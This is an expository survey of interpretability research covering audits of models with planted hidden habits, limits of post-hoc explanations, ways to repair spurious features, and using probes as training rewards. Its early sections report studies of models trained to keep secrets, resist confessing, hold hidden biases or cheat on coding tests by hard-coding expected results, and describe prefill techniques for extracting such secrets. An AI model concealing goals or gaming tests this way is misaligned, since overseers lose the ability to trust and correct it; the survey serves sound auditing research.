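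In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender. The most effective techniques needed no access to the model's internals. One was to write the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. Sparse autoencoders helped less, as did the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next word. The investigator knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it only had to choose between two answers.

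In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open task. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every run and had one extra tool in most. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the habit.

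| Extra tool | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's side of a chat, with generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Continuing a partly written answer, with generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little for any type of model. Steering activations towards confession worked better, as did an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Results also depended on how the models had learned their habits. On the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the habit, tools that used activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models trained more strongly not to confess, these tools did nearly 4 points worse than chat alone. No tool helped much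 with the hardest group.

One autoencoder result shows how an explanation can suggest a hypothesis. When the investigator only chatted with a model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation, it found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With an autoencoder, the investigator noticed features related to regulation, asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 runs. But it found the bias in 15 runs by having the model continue partly written answers, with generated prompts. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder found features about the format of such problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

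Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. They add that the gap between what a tool reveals and what the investigator makes of it may narrow as investigators become more capable. They did not use linear probes, which require someone to choose a property in advance.

Neither study tested feature attribution, but *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did. It used 720 small language models that made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten fields. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields. The investigator saw a model's answers to ten examples, sometimes with one tool's output for those examples, and then had to predict the model's other decisions.

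They first worked out how much any tool could help. Let $D$ be the examples, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's decision on a new input $X$. The best possible gain in accuracy from adding $W$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the decision beyond what the investigator already has. If $I$ is 0.02, for example, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points. If asking the model already reveals its rule, a tool that finds the same rule adds nothing.

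When the researchers had trained models to explain their rules truthfully, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool for examining their internals. When a model gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based attribution improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that attribution did better because gradient scores depended on which fields affected the decision, whereas the other tools mostly reflected which fields and values were present in the input. But the investigator knew that the answer lay in ten named fields, which made the task much easier than finding an unexpected habit.

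Models with planted faults may also be unrepresentative. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the success of activation oracles varied substantially with how researchers had trained a habit into a model, even when the habit was equally strong. It suggests that tests on narrowly trained models make interpretability tools look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted clinical biases. All three tools that used the models' internals helped to find racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find.

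### When the investigator reports too much

Finding a planted fault is less useful if the investigator also reports many others that aren't there. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured both detections and false reports. They trained models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, and planted one fault in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The language model GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions from the copies. It wrote simpler formulas that closely matched the models, and found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs.

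The prompt called for problems in three forms that matched the three kinds of planted flaw, so the investigator had some idea of what to look for, even though the prompt didn't mention that any flaws had been planted. A conventional program written to find these kinds of flaw found all 24.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60 per cent failed. Most of the failures described something real but too small to count, and 15 per cent of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. A hospital would have to test every report, though this is easy for anyone who can run the model.

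The investigator also listed 601 relationships in the unaltered models that it found medically surprising. Only 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of variables. An ordinary regression produced a shorter list, of which 28 per cent held. A model may have learned noise, so an accurate description of it can still be wrong about patients.

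### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better explanations can't close this gap by themselves. Let $f$ be the real phenomenon, $h$ a model that predicts it and $g$ an explanation of the model. Testing $h$ on new data shows whether its predictions match real outcomes, and testing $g$ for faithfulness shows whether it matches $h$. Neither test shows whether $h$ reaches its predictions the way $f$ produces its outcomes.

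In one example, a set of networks detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays, and saliency maps highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, which confirmed that the networks relied on the markers. The markers had predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half of their performance.

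Here the explanation revealed the fault, but only to someone who knew what the markers were. A map highlights a marker in the same way it highlights a cloudy patch of lung. To decide that the patch is evidence of disease and the marker isn't, a reader has to know something about X-rays and where these came from.

Testing on more hospitals won't always expose such a fault. If staff everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones, a network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease will make the same predictions on every X-ray anyone can collect. Telling them apart would require an X-ray of a sick patient in the position usual for healthy ones, or an image altered to show one. A faithful explanation would be valuable here because it could show that one network uses position when its test results could not. But Oh and Jin are right that it wouldn't show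 that position is irrelevant to the disease.

Their last case is a model that is right about every possible input but may still work differently from the phenomenon. For example, one program can add the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, while another computes $n(n+1)/2$. Their outputs always match, but a perfect explanation of the second would be a false account of the first. One reply is to build knowledge of causes into the model, so that it has to work as the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin answer that this knowledge would still come from outside the model, just at an earlier stage.

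They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more optimistic, arguing that explanations can produce scientific insight without a full account of the model's workings. But it also requires that explanations be presented as approximations and pass rigorous empirical tests.

Engineers looking for faults also need outside knowledge because the same feature can be a fault in one setting and useful in another. If a tag marks X-rays from a hospital's emergency department, it may help predict which patients there are seriously ill. A network that relies on the tag could still fail at a hospital that doesn't use such tags. An attribution map that highlights the tag would look the same whichever hospital the engineer planned to use the network at.

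## Why finding a fault does not remove it

Explaining a network doesn't change its weights. An engineer may see that a network relies on a hospital's tag in X-ray images, and know enough about X-rays to recognise this as a fault, but the fault remains until someone repairs the network. The repair usually needs things that the explanation doesn't supply, such as new data or a way to check for side effects.

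### The explanation is absent from the loss

Each step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient of the loss $L$ from the weights. A post-hoc explanation is a function $E(f_\theta, x)$ of the finished network and an input, and $E$ does not appear in $L$. If two teams train the same network from the same starting weights, on the same X-rays in the same order, and only one team then computes attribution maps, both teams still have exactly the same weights.

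Explaining the network earlier, while it is still training, does not by itself change what it learns. Engineers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Even if they explained every checkpoint, the next training step would still depend only on the loss. An explanation affects training only if someone acts on it, for example by stopping early or removing some of the training images.

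Training also tends to preserve a fault that helps predict the right answer. The earlier network had the score $s = d + 3t$, where $t$ records the tag. If an engineer set the weight of 3 to 0 by hand and resumed training on the same X-rays, gradient descent would raise it again, because using the tag still lowers the loss.

### The available repairs

The tag is a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but that the model shouldn't rely on. Someone who finds such a feature has several options.

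| Action | What changes | What it needs besides the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the model | Nothing in the network | Authority to refuse it, and an alternative |
| Change the data and retrain | Potentially all the weights | Data in which spurious features don't predict the answer, and another training run |
| Refit the last layer | The last layer's weights | A small dataset of the same kind |
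| Edit weights | A few chosen weights | The desired output, a place to edit, and tests for side effects |
| Erase a direction | Activations at one layer | Labelled examples of the concept, and a way to separate it from useful information |
| Steer at run time | Activations, whenever the model runs | A direction, a strength, and control over every run |

### One mark replaces another

Changing the data can go wrong even if the explanation is correct. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays show arthritis, and let $y$ be 1 for those and −1 for the rest. Each X-ray also has three features that take the values 1 and −1. The visible signs in the joint, $d$, match $y$ in 80 per cent of cases. A watermark, $w$, matches $y$ in 95 per cent, because a specialist clinic adds it. A marker in the corner, $m$, matches $w$ in 90 per cent but is otherwise unrelated to the disease. Errors in $d$ are unrelated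 to $w$ and $m$.

The weighted sum with the lowest average loss is then

$$s = 1.39\,d + 2.94\,w + 0\,m,$$

where $s$ is the log-odds of arthritis. The first two weights are $\ln(0.80/0.20)$ and $\ln(0.95/0.05)$. The marker gets 0 because it adds nothing once the classifier has the watermark.

An attribution map reveals the watermark, so the team crops it out of every image and retrains. The marker matches the diagnosis in $0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 86$ per cent of cases, and the new classifier is

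$$s = 1.39\,d + 1.82\,m.$$

In both classifiers, the mark has a larger weight than the joint, so it determines the answer whenever the two conflict. The table compares accuracy at the original hospital with accuracy at another one, where the marks are unrelated to arthritis.

| Marks left in the training images | Original hospital (%) | New hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark and marker | 95 | 50 |
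| Marker only | 86 | 50 |
| Neither | 80 | 80 |

The team has removed the fault it found, but the classifier still does no better than chance at the new hospital. The team could not have foreseen this even from a perfectly faithful explanation of the first classifier, because that explanation would correctly give the marker a score of 0.

Similarly, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, 2023) reports that reducing an image model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others, and that even methods designed to combat shortcuts struggle when there are several. One shortcut, a watermark, affected nearly every modern vision model.

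The harm done by the remaining shortcut depends on its strength. *MiMu* (2025) found that models relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks, and that models trained with both often performed between models trained with only one of them. In the X-ray example, if the marker had matched the diagnosis in fewer than 80 per cent of cases, the joint would have had the larger weight and removing the watermark would have worked.

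### Refitting only the last layer

A network trained on spurious features may also have learned the useful ones but given them too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) therefore keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer, using a small dataset in which the spurious correlation doesn't hold. For large image models, this took minutes on a single GPU. If the team refitted the three weights in the X-ray example on enough images from the new hospital, both marks would get a weight of about 0 and the joint would keep its weight of 1.39.

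The main difficulty is building the dataset. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes it as a group-balanced set, for example with equal numbers of healthy and arthritic joints among the X-rays with a watermark and among those without. Building one requires knowing which feature is spurious. If a team balanced only the watermark, the marker could still be a useful predictor.

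The useful features also have to reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard them in earlier layers. On several standard benchmarks, refitting on selected features from all layers significantly improved accuracy on the group for which each model was least accurate.

### Locating a fact and editing it

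In the first X-ray classifier, an engineer could set the watermark's weight to 0. A large network usually has no single weight for a watermark or a fact, so the engineer first has to choose where to make the change. The natural choice is where the network stores the information.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They used 652 facts that the model knew, such as the country Paris is in. To locate a fact, they used a method called Causal Tracing. They first added noise to the model's representation of the subject, "Paris", which made the right answer less likely. They then copied activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, five adjacent layers at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

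$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact. The researchers then used an editing method called ROME to change one layer's weights so that the model would give a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by the rise in that answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

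The tracing effect didn't predict where edits would succeed. Its correlation with edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

One reason for caution is that ROME rarely failed. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in scores on average, so tracing could have been more useful, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

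"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. Information builds up from layer to layer, and an edit to one layer may override what the others contribute. On this view, Causal Tracing can correctly locate a fact without showing where to edit it, and a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. The experiments covered simple facts in short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J, so other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

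### Erasing a concept

Erasing a direction can test whether a network uses a concept, and engineers can also use it to try to stop the network from using one. The risk is that the probe's direction includes useful information. The first lender in the probing example had activations $h_1$ for finances and $h_2$ for gender, and computed its score as $s = h_1$, ignoring gender. Suppose the probe for gender also picks up some information about finances, so that its direction is $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$. Removing that direction changes the score to

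$$s = h_1 + 0.6\,(-0.6\,h_1 + 0.8\,h_2) = 0.64\,h_1 + 0.48\,h_2.$$

Women, for whom $h_2$ is 1, now gain 0.48 and men lose 0.48. The attempt to remove gender has made the model use it, which it didn't do before. Removing a second direction at right angles to the first would delete the financial information too, since the activation has only two dimensions.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use other features even when the concept's own features separate the labels perfectly. This happens when the other features help separate the examples closest to the boundary, because using them gives the probe a wider margin. The proof assumes that the network's representation is fixed and that training maximises this margin.

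They also tested classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so a good removal method should not have affected them. In one experiment, the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negative words such as "nobody". Whenever the concept and the task label were correlated in the data, repeated erasure eventually made the classifier no better than guessing. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60 per cent.

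Stopping the erasure early didn't solve the problem. One test used an artificial task where the two labels matched 80 per cent of the time. When accuracy first dropped, changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure began. Training the network against a probe, so that the probe could no longer find the concept, also failed to remove it fully and made some classifiers that hadn't used the concept start using it.

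Kumar and colleagues expect other methods based on probes to fail in similar ways, but they tested only repeated projection and training against a probe. Gentler erasers such as LEACE did much less damage in the tests on BERT described earlier. Kumar and colleagues suggest instead adding pairs of texts that differ only in the concept and training the classifier to represent both texts the same way. This avoids deleting useful features if the pairs are good, but someone has to write enough of them to cover the ways the concept appears.

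### A successful repair

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used an explanation to remove a spurious feature without any data in which it differed from the correct label. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

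They then used sparse autoencoders to divide the activations into features, and an approximation based on Integrated Gradients to estimate which features affected the classifier's accuracy, which gave a list of 67 features. For each one, they read passages in which it was strongly active and checked which words it made more likely. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to the job, such as features that promoted words associated with women, and set their activations to 0. An optional last step fine-tuned the edited classifier on the original data.

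The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 per cent in the gender column.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then fine-tuned | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
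| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Fine-tuning slightly lowered its gender score, though it could have shifted the classifier's reliance to another sign of gender, as happened with the corner marker. A likely reason it did not is that the 55 features covered most of the ways gender reached the classifier.

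The researchers had built the dataset, so they knew gender was the shortcut when they judged the features. Someone who didn't suspect a shortcut might have kept more of the features. The model also had only 70 million weights, and 67 features is a short enough list for people to read. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a post-hoc explanation can guide a repair when a person can recognise the irrelevant parts and remove them all.

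### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Steering changes a language model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a multiple of some direction:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives a stronger effect. The addition does not change the weights, so the fault returns whenever the model runs without it.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with simpler ways to change a model's behaviour. They tried to make two Gemma-2 models include each of 500 concepts in their answers. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. The study also measured how well most of the methods detected concepts in text.

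| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small change to activations) | | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | | 0.676 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
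| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A direction that reliably detects a concept may be of little use for controlling it. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Poor labels explain part of the autoencoders' result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and layer. With these features, autoencoders scored almost as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. Some features therefore steer well, but an engineer fixing a particular fault may not find a good one for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled" damage to the model.

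More recent steering methods are stronger. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained steering to imitate the effect of a prompt on the activations, and its best version, A-PSR, beat both prompting and LoRA on the AxBench score. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, then compared 23 methods and also measured effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing larger side effects overall. These are some of their results for the smaller Gemma-2 model on English prompts, with each quality graded from 0 to 2:

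| Method | Gain in use of the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A model with several faults may need several corrections at once. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 directions in combinations of up to four. As the researchers combined more directions, the model expressed the intended traits less well and its text became less coherent, whichever method they used to combine them.

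These studies mostly measure how well a method adds a topic or trait, which may be easier or harder than removing a fault. Prompting also has an advantage with models trained to follow instructions, and it can't be used on an X-ray classifier. But where prompting works, it doesn't require explaining the model's activations.

### Training, testing and adjusting

A diagnosis made after training can still prevent harm. A hospital that learns about the tag can reject the network before anyone uses it on patients, even if no one knows how to repair it. The diagnosis can also show which examples to collect for the next round of training, such as X-rays of healthy joints that carry the tag. Marks and colleagues' classifier shows how much a diagnosis can improve further training, even on the same biased data.

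Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* criticizes this way of developing models as "guess-and-check". Developers train a model, evaluate it, change the data or the objective, and train again. They can't see in advance what a change will do, and they have to hope that their evaluations catch everything they care about. Goodfire is developing tools to guide training directly, so it has a stake in this argument, but the X-ray example supports part of it. The team's explanation was correct and cropping out the watermark was a sensible response, yet the retrained classifier did no better at the new hospital.

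"Guess-and-check" describes what the team could do next less fairly. Explaining the second classifier would reveal the marker, and a third round of training would reach 80 per cent at both hospitals. Testing on X-rays from the new hospital would show after each round whether the change had worked. This process fails if people can't recognise the next shortcut, as with the blurred backgrounds in the earlier experiments, or if there are too many shortcuts to remove one at a time. Repeating it is also far more expensive for a large language model than for an X-ray classifier.

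Blocking a fault during training can also fail, as Goodfire shows with the example of a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang. Subtracting the "pirate" direction from each gradient update eventually stops working, because the slang still helps to predict the text and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire instead wants methods that use interpretability tools during training to select what a model learns from each example without working against the loss.

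## Putting the explanation into the training objective

Researchers can make an explanation affect training by adding a term to the loss that scores it:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,R\big(E(f_\theta, x)\big).$$

Here $E$ is the explanation, $R$ is a number that grows as the explanation departs from what people want, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $R$ relative to accuracy. Gradient descent then lowers $R$ along with the ordinary loss. The network's behaviour improves only if a better explanation requires better behaviour, and training can weaken the connection between explanation and behaviour.

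### Penalising gradients at marked features

The best-known early version comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A person marks the parts of each training example that shouldn't affect the answer. If $A_{nd}$ is 1 where feature $d$ of example $n$ is marked and 0 elsewhere, the loss is

$$\sum_n \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n), y_n\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_k(x_n)\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

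where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The first term penalises wrong answers and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term adds up the squared gradients at the marked features, so the network pays for responding to slight changes in them.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients at irrelevant features because nobody knows how large the gradients at relevant ones should be. They recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size. Engineers usually choose such settings by measuring accuracy on examples held back from training, but here that would favour having no penalty, because those examples contain the same shortcut.

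They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images. With the squares marked for the penalty, test accuracy rose to about the 96 per cent that the same network reached on digits without squares.

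Only some of the examples need marks. In an artificial task with two equally valid rules, networks always learned the same one unless the penalty discouraged it. Marking about 5 per cent of the examples was enough to make them learn the other rule, and 0.2 per cent was enough if every training batch included marked examples.

Ross and colleagues also tried to do without marks. They trained a network, found the features with the largest gradients, penalised those features in a second network, and repeated the process. On the digits, the second network already ignored the squares. This could help with faults that nobody suspects, but the procedure produces a set of networks that rely on different features, and an expert still has to decide which network is right.

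### Why a small gradient is not enough

The penalty acts on gradients at the training examples, and a gradient can differ greatly from the effect of a larger change. Suppose an X-ray network computes

$$s = d + 9t^2 - 6t^3,$$

where $d$ summarises the signs of disease and $t$ is 1 if the image carries a hospital's tag and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient with respect to the tag is $18t - 18t^2$, which is 0 at both $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. Every training image therefore has a penalty of exactly 0, yet adding the tag raises the score by 3. If the tag predicts the diagnosis in the training data, the ordinary part of the loss favours a function like this one.

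*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) analyses the problem for a standard statistical model of smooth functions. It proves that changing an irrelevant feature can still change the output even when the gradient for that feature is 0 at every training example. The change becomes small only if the functions are very smooth. A small network trained on two features behaved as the theorem suggests: its decision boundary ignored the irrelevant feature near the training points but curved between them. Strongly penalising large weights straightened the boundary, but this also dampens the response to useful features, so it can lower accuracy.

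They recommend altering the marked features during training and requiring the right answer anyway. With $m$ equal to 1 at marked features and 0 elsewhere, the loss for one example is

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_i| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \epsilon \odot m), y\big).$$

The second term is the loss under the most harmful change of up to $\kappa$ in each marked feature. Finding that change exactly is hard, so the method approximates the term by searching for a harmful change or by computing an upper bound on the loss.

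Randomly changing irrelevant features during training works less well when there are many of them. In a linear example by Heo and colleagues, $D$ irrelevant features each equal the right answer, and one relevant feature equals it plus noise of variance $1/K$. After training, the relevant feature gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K = 10$, that weight is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features but 0.01 for 990, because the random changes average out across the irrelevant features.

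Combining the two approaches worked better than either alone on a harder version of the digit test, where the misleading signal filled half of the image. Accuracy on the worst digit was 46 per cent with the gradient penalty alone, 51 per cent with altered features alone, and 96 per cent with both.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, kept the gradient penalty but applied it to a region around each example:

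$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|.$$

This addresses the X-ray example. The score can't rise by 3 between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ unless the slope is at least 3 somewhere in between, and here it reaches 4.5 at $t = 0.5$. More generally, if the gradient for the marked features is at most $\delta$ throughout a region, moving those features a distance $r$ within it changes the output by at most $\delta r$. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of test images, in per cent.

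| Training | Digits with a decoy | Skin images with a decoy | Skin lesions | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty at each example | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| That penalty plus altered features | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Guaranteed bound on gradients in a region | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

The original penalty did much better than no penalty, and the regional version did better still. Some of these averages come from training runs with widely differing results. On plant leaves, for example, the standard deviation for the original penalty was over 20 points. On skin lesions, that penalty also lowered average accuracy from 82.0 to 72.5 per cent, and Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to both relevant and irrelevant features. They report the guaranteed bound only for smaller networks. For larger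 ones, they searched for steep gradients, and such a search can miss the steepest.

*Right for Better Reasons* criticizes gradients on similar grounds and replaces them in the penalty with estimates of how much each training example influences a prediction.

### Better-looking maps, similar behaviour

The 2026 study *Right for the Wrong Reasons* compared penalties on explanations with a simpler use of the same marks. Its images showed clothing on photo backgrounds, with one of three shortcuts added: a coloured patch in a corner, a type of background that matched the item, or a colour cast over the whole image. Two training methods penalised gradient maps that highlighted anything outside the clothing. Another used the marks to cut out the clothing and trained the network on both the cut-outs and the full images.

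| | Penalties on the map | Training on cut-outs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest average gain in accuracy without the shortcut | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Effect on the share of the map inside the clothing | Up to 14 points more, on average | Smaller gains |

The penalties therefore improved the maps much more than the networks' behaviour. The researchers chose each method's strength based on its accuracy on test images where the shortcut was random, so the gain of 1.6 points may be an overestimate. The maps improved most when computed with gradient methods, which resemble the penalised explanation, and less with occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

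In one case, a combination of methods made a network more accurate and less reliant on the patch. Its maps highlighted the clothing more but became less faithful. The researchers interpret this to mean that training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network, which still relied partly on the patch.

Cut-outs helped with patches and backgrounds because they remove the shortcut and leave the object intact. They helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the clothing. An engineer who can remove a shortcut from the data may therefore hardly need a penalty on explanations.

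*Right for the Wrong Reasons* doesn't reject such penalties altogether. It cites networks that locate the tip of a crack in metal. For these networks, researchers derived the target explanation from the physical stress around the crack. A person's outline of an object is a much weaker guide to what a network should use. The study also penalised gradients only at the training images, so it didn't test the regional penalties, which there is stronger theoretical reason to expect to change behaviour.

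### Using probes as rewards

People can feasibly mark an irrelevant patch in an image, but false claims by a language model are harder to supervise. Checking a statement about a historical figure takes an expert or a web search, and training can require a very large number of such checks. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to reduce the work each check takes. They applied the method to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google language model with 12 billion weights, to reduce its hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

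Gemma first answered questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the factual claims and checked them with web searches. It also graded Gemma's attempts to fix its mistakes. The researchers trained four probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce these judgements, then trained Gemma as follows:

1. Gemma writes an answer, and one probe marks the words that make up each factual claim.
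2. Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. For each doubtful claim, a separate prompt asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it, and Gemma writes several attempts.
4. A probe for retractions or a probe for corrections scores each attempt. The original Gemma also grades the attempt for legibility and relevance, and the reward is the product of all three scores.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make attempts with high rewards more likely.

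After about 360 rounds of updates, the full system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure has three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points | Needs the probes while the model runs? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 | No |
| Corrections placed in the text lead to fewer false claims later in the answer | 35 | Yes |
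| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged claims | 13 | Yes |

Only 10 points of the 58 per cent reduction come from the new weights alone. The other 48 need probes to check each answer as Gemma writes it, and the best result also used 32 attempts at each correction, with the reward probes helping to pick one. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 30 per cent with the same monitoring and its own corrections placed in the text. Goodfire's summary, *Features as Rewards*, acknowledges that some of the largest part of the reduction comes from placing corrections in the text. The full system is useful, but training had a much smaller effect on the model's unaided answers.

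The model achieved this while making almost as many factual claims as before training. Without corrections in the text, its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed, though it lost 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to compute the rewards for the first 300 rounds would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 for their method.

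Gemini also graded the final answers, using much the same procedure that had produced the labels for the probes. If it consistently labeled certain false claims as true, training could have reproduced that error and the evaluation would have missed it. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

The probes contributed information that was missing from Gemma's own written grades. With 256 attempts at each correction, choosing by probe score gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than choosing by those grades. This is another case of a model using the information it contains poorly. Goodfire suggests that the model may fail to determine whether a user wants facts or fiction, that earlier training may have favoured confident answers, or that the parts of the network that check a fact may be poorly connected to those that state it. The probe can serve as a reward whichever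 of these is true, as long as its score reliably tracks whether a correction is right.

### Why the reward comes from a frozen copy

During training, the reward probes read the activations of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model in training. Write $h_0(y)$ for the original's activations on a text $y$, $h_\theta(y)$ for those of the model in training, and $p$ for the probe's score. The two possible rewards are

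$$p\big(h_0(y)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p\big(h_\theta(y)\big).$$

In the first, the weights $\theta$ can affect the reward only by changing the text, whereas in the second they could also raise it by changing the activations without changing the text. Freezing the copy prevents this, but a high-scoring text may still be inaccurate, because a probe can also be wrong about text.

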